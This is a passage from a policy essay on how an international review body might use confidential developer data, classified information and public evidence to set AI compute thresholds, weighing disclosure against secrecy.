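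*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would have allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each of the panel's working groups and given industry its own advisory council. That seems reasonable for a large group that drafts public chapters, but in a cleared team of six, three such experts would be half the team.

### States with developers and states without

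The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent, according to the UN panel. Governments that host developers can pass laws to obtain the developers' records or negotiate for access. Other governments have to rely on what the companies or the host governments release. Most of these governments, including many advanced economies, also lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so sending them the data would not be enough to put them on equal terms with the host governments.

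A review body could at least release its summary to every state at the same time and let each one ask the checkers questions. It could also pay experts from states without developers to serve on the cleared teams. The UN panel allows no more than two members of any nationality, and a similar rule would stop one host state from dominating a team.

The United States and China would probably not let each other's nationals read their leading developers' training logs. Even ordinary appointments can cause disputes. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated. A workable alternative might be for each country to have its own team, with both teams using the same public plan and code. Observers from third countries, accepted by both sides,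 could confirm that each team followed the plan, but they would be less able to tell whether a government had withheld a developer's best results.

It is also unclear which institution would organise such reviews. The UN panel has no regulatory or enforcement powers. In September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration on keeping AI under human control, and dpa-AFX reports that Guterres noted a call to explore an institution that could enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. No such institution exists yet, and it would need legal authority to receive trade secrets and punish leaks.

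### When a government objects to evidence it cannot see

Suppose a draft summary for governments says that the compute needed for a certain capability fell about fivefold last year, and labels the finding "checked confidential data". One delegation thinks the figure is too low. Unlike a delegation at the IPCC, it cannot trace the figure to a source that reviewers could read.

Deleting the line would give every state a veto over confidential evidence. Showing the records to the delegation would break the promise to the developers, and other states would ask for the same. The delegation could instead put its questions to the checkers, who would answer before the vote. If it still objected, the line would stay, with the estimate based only on public sources beside it and the objection in a footnote. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025)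 sets out a similar proposal by Morse and colleagues, under which an advisory council could have reviewed the UN panel's annual report and added footnotes.

The UN panel, by contrast, reports to the General Assembly up to twice a year, but its findings need no UN approval. The governments that set it up disagreed about how much influence to keep. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted states to give some administrative and governance guidance, while the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. Not requiring approval protects scientists from pressure over individual lines, but it also means that no government has committed itself to their findings.

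A threshold that binds states needs that commitment. The cleanest solution is to separate the finding from the decision. Experts would be responsible for the estimate of g, which governments could question but not rewrite. Governments would approve the threshold and would have to explain publicly any departure from the agreed formula's result. A delegation that distrusted the confidential evidence could then argue for the cautious public estimate without claiming that the analysts were wrong.

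### Data that a state has classified

A company can agree to show a trade secret to a cleared team, but it cannot release information that a government has classified. If a developer trains a model under a defence contract, even a team that has seen all the developer's other data might not be able to see the compute total. The UN panel could not ask for it in any case, because the General Assembly limited the panel's work to non-military matters.

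Intelligence about another country raises the opposite problem. A government might claim to have secret evidence that a foreign laboratory reached a dangerous capability with very little compute. That government would have a reason to exaggerate if a lower cap would hurt a competitor. An international team could not normally read the evidence, and members from the accused country certainly could not.

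The review body should treat both kinds of statement as unchecked claims. It could respond to the claim about the foreign laboratory by looking for other evidence, such as undeclared chips or a published model with similar efficiency, but it should not raise or lower the common cap on the claim alone. A government that believes its own secret evidence can still set a stricter limit at home. A government with classified training runs could at least declare how many it has left out of the data, so that other states know the record is incomplete.

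### When publishing the evidence spreads the method

Publishing evidence about efficiency can make the problem under review worse. Suppose a developer finds a method that cuts the compute needed for a dangerous capability from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, and the review body describes it in enough detail for outsiders to check the claim. Every laboratory can then copy the method. Developers limited to 10^24 FLOP, previously a tenth of what the capability required, can now reach it, and the cap has to fall tenfold for all of them.

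Publishing a pooled result reveals far less than describing the method. Rivals would still learn that a gain of that size is possible, which may help them achieve it. The analysts could reduce this effect by giving a range and waiting until several developers had made similar gains, but the cap would stay too high while they waited. The body could instead lower the cap at once and publish the explanation later, although developers would then spend a few months under a limit they could not yet contest.

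Developers should not decide alone which details are too dangerous to publish, since they also benefit commercially from secrecy. A developer that wants a detail removed on safety grounds should tell the analysts exactly what a rival could do with it. The settings of an unpublished training method might well pass this test, but the total compute of an old training run would not. The restriction should end once somebody else publishes the method, because secrecy then protects only the developer's reputation.

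### The case for using public evidence only

If a review used no confidential data, a university in Kenya could rerun the calculation as easily as a government agency in Washington. Developers could not choose which records to show reviewers, and nobody would have to trust a six-person team that had access to confidential data and might have ties to industry. Outsiders could also find mistakes that cleared analysts might miss for years, as one outsider did in Epoch AI's database. Developers would have more reason to publish, because a company that wanted a higher cap would have to make its evidence public.

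The rule would work well for a threshold that follows the leading models, because a law could require developers to publish the compute totals of finished runs. It works less well for a threshold meant to limit danger. Developers could publish only the comparisons that make progress look slow, and public estimates already differ so widely that governments would have to choose a number based largely on how cautious they are. Publishing the estimate with and without confidential data keeps most of the rule's benefit, because any state can still use the figure based only on public data.

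### The case for full disclosure

Supporters of full disclosure can point to medicine and pesticides. The FDA's experts had read the unfavourable antidepressant trials, but the journals' exaggeration of the drugs' benefits became known only when outsiders obtained the files. A cleared team could likewise reach correct findings that persuade no one, or make errors that no one notices. If a technology could cause a catastrophe, the people at risk have a strong claim to see the evidence a government uses to set limits on it.

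This argument is convincing for compute totals, because a short delay before publication would prevent most of the commercial harm. Developers should publish these totals in full, including compute used in post-training, and the rules they used to count them.

Full disclosure of a training method would let outsiders check the cap, but it would also help them get around it. Medicine differs in this respect, because disclosing a full drug trial, such as one of Tamiflu, doesn't help readers do harm.
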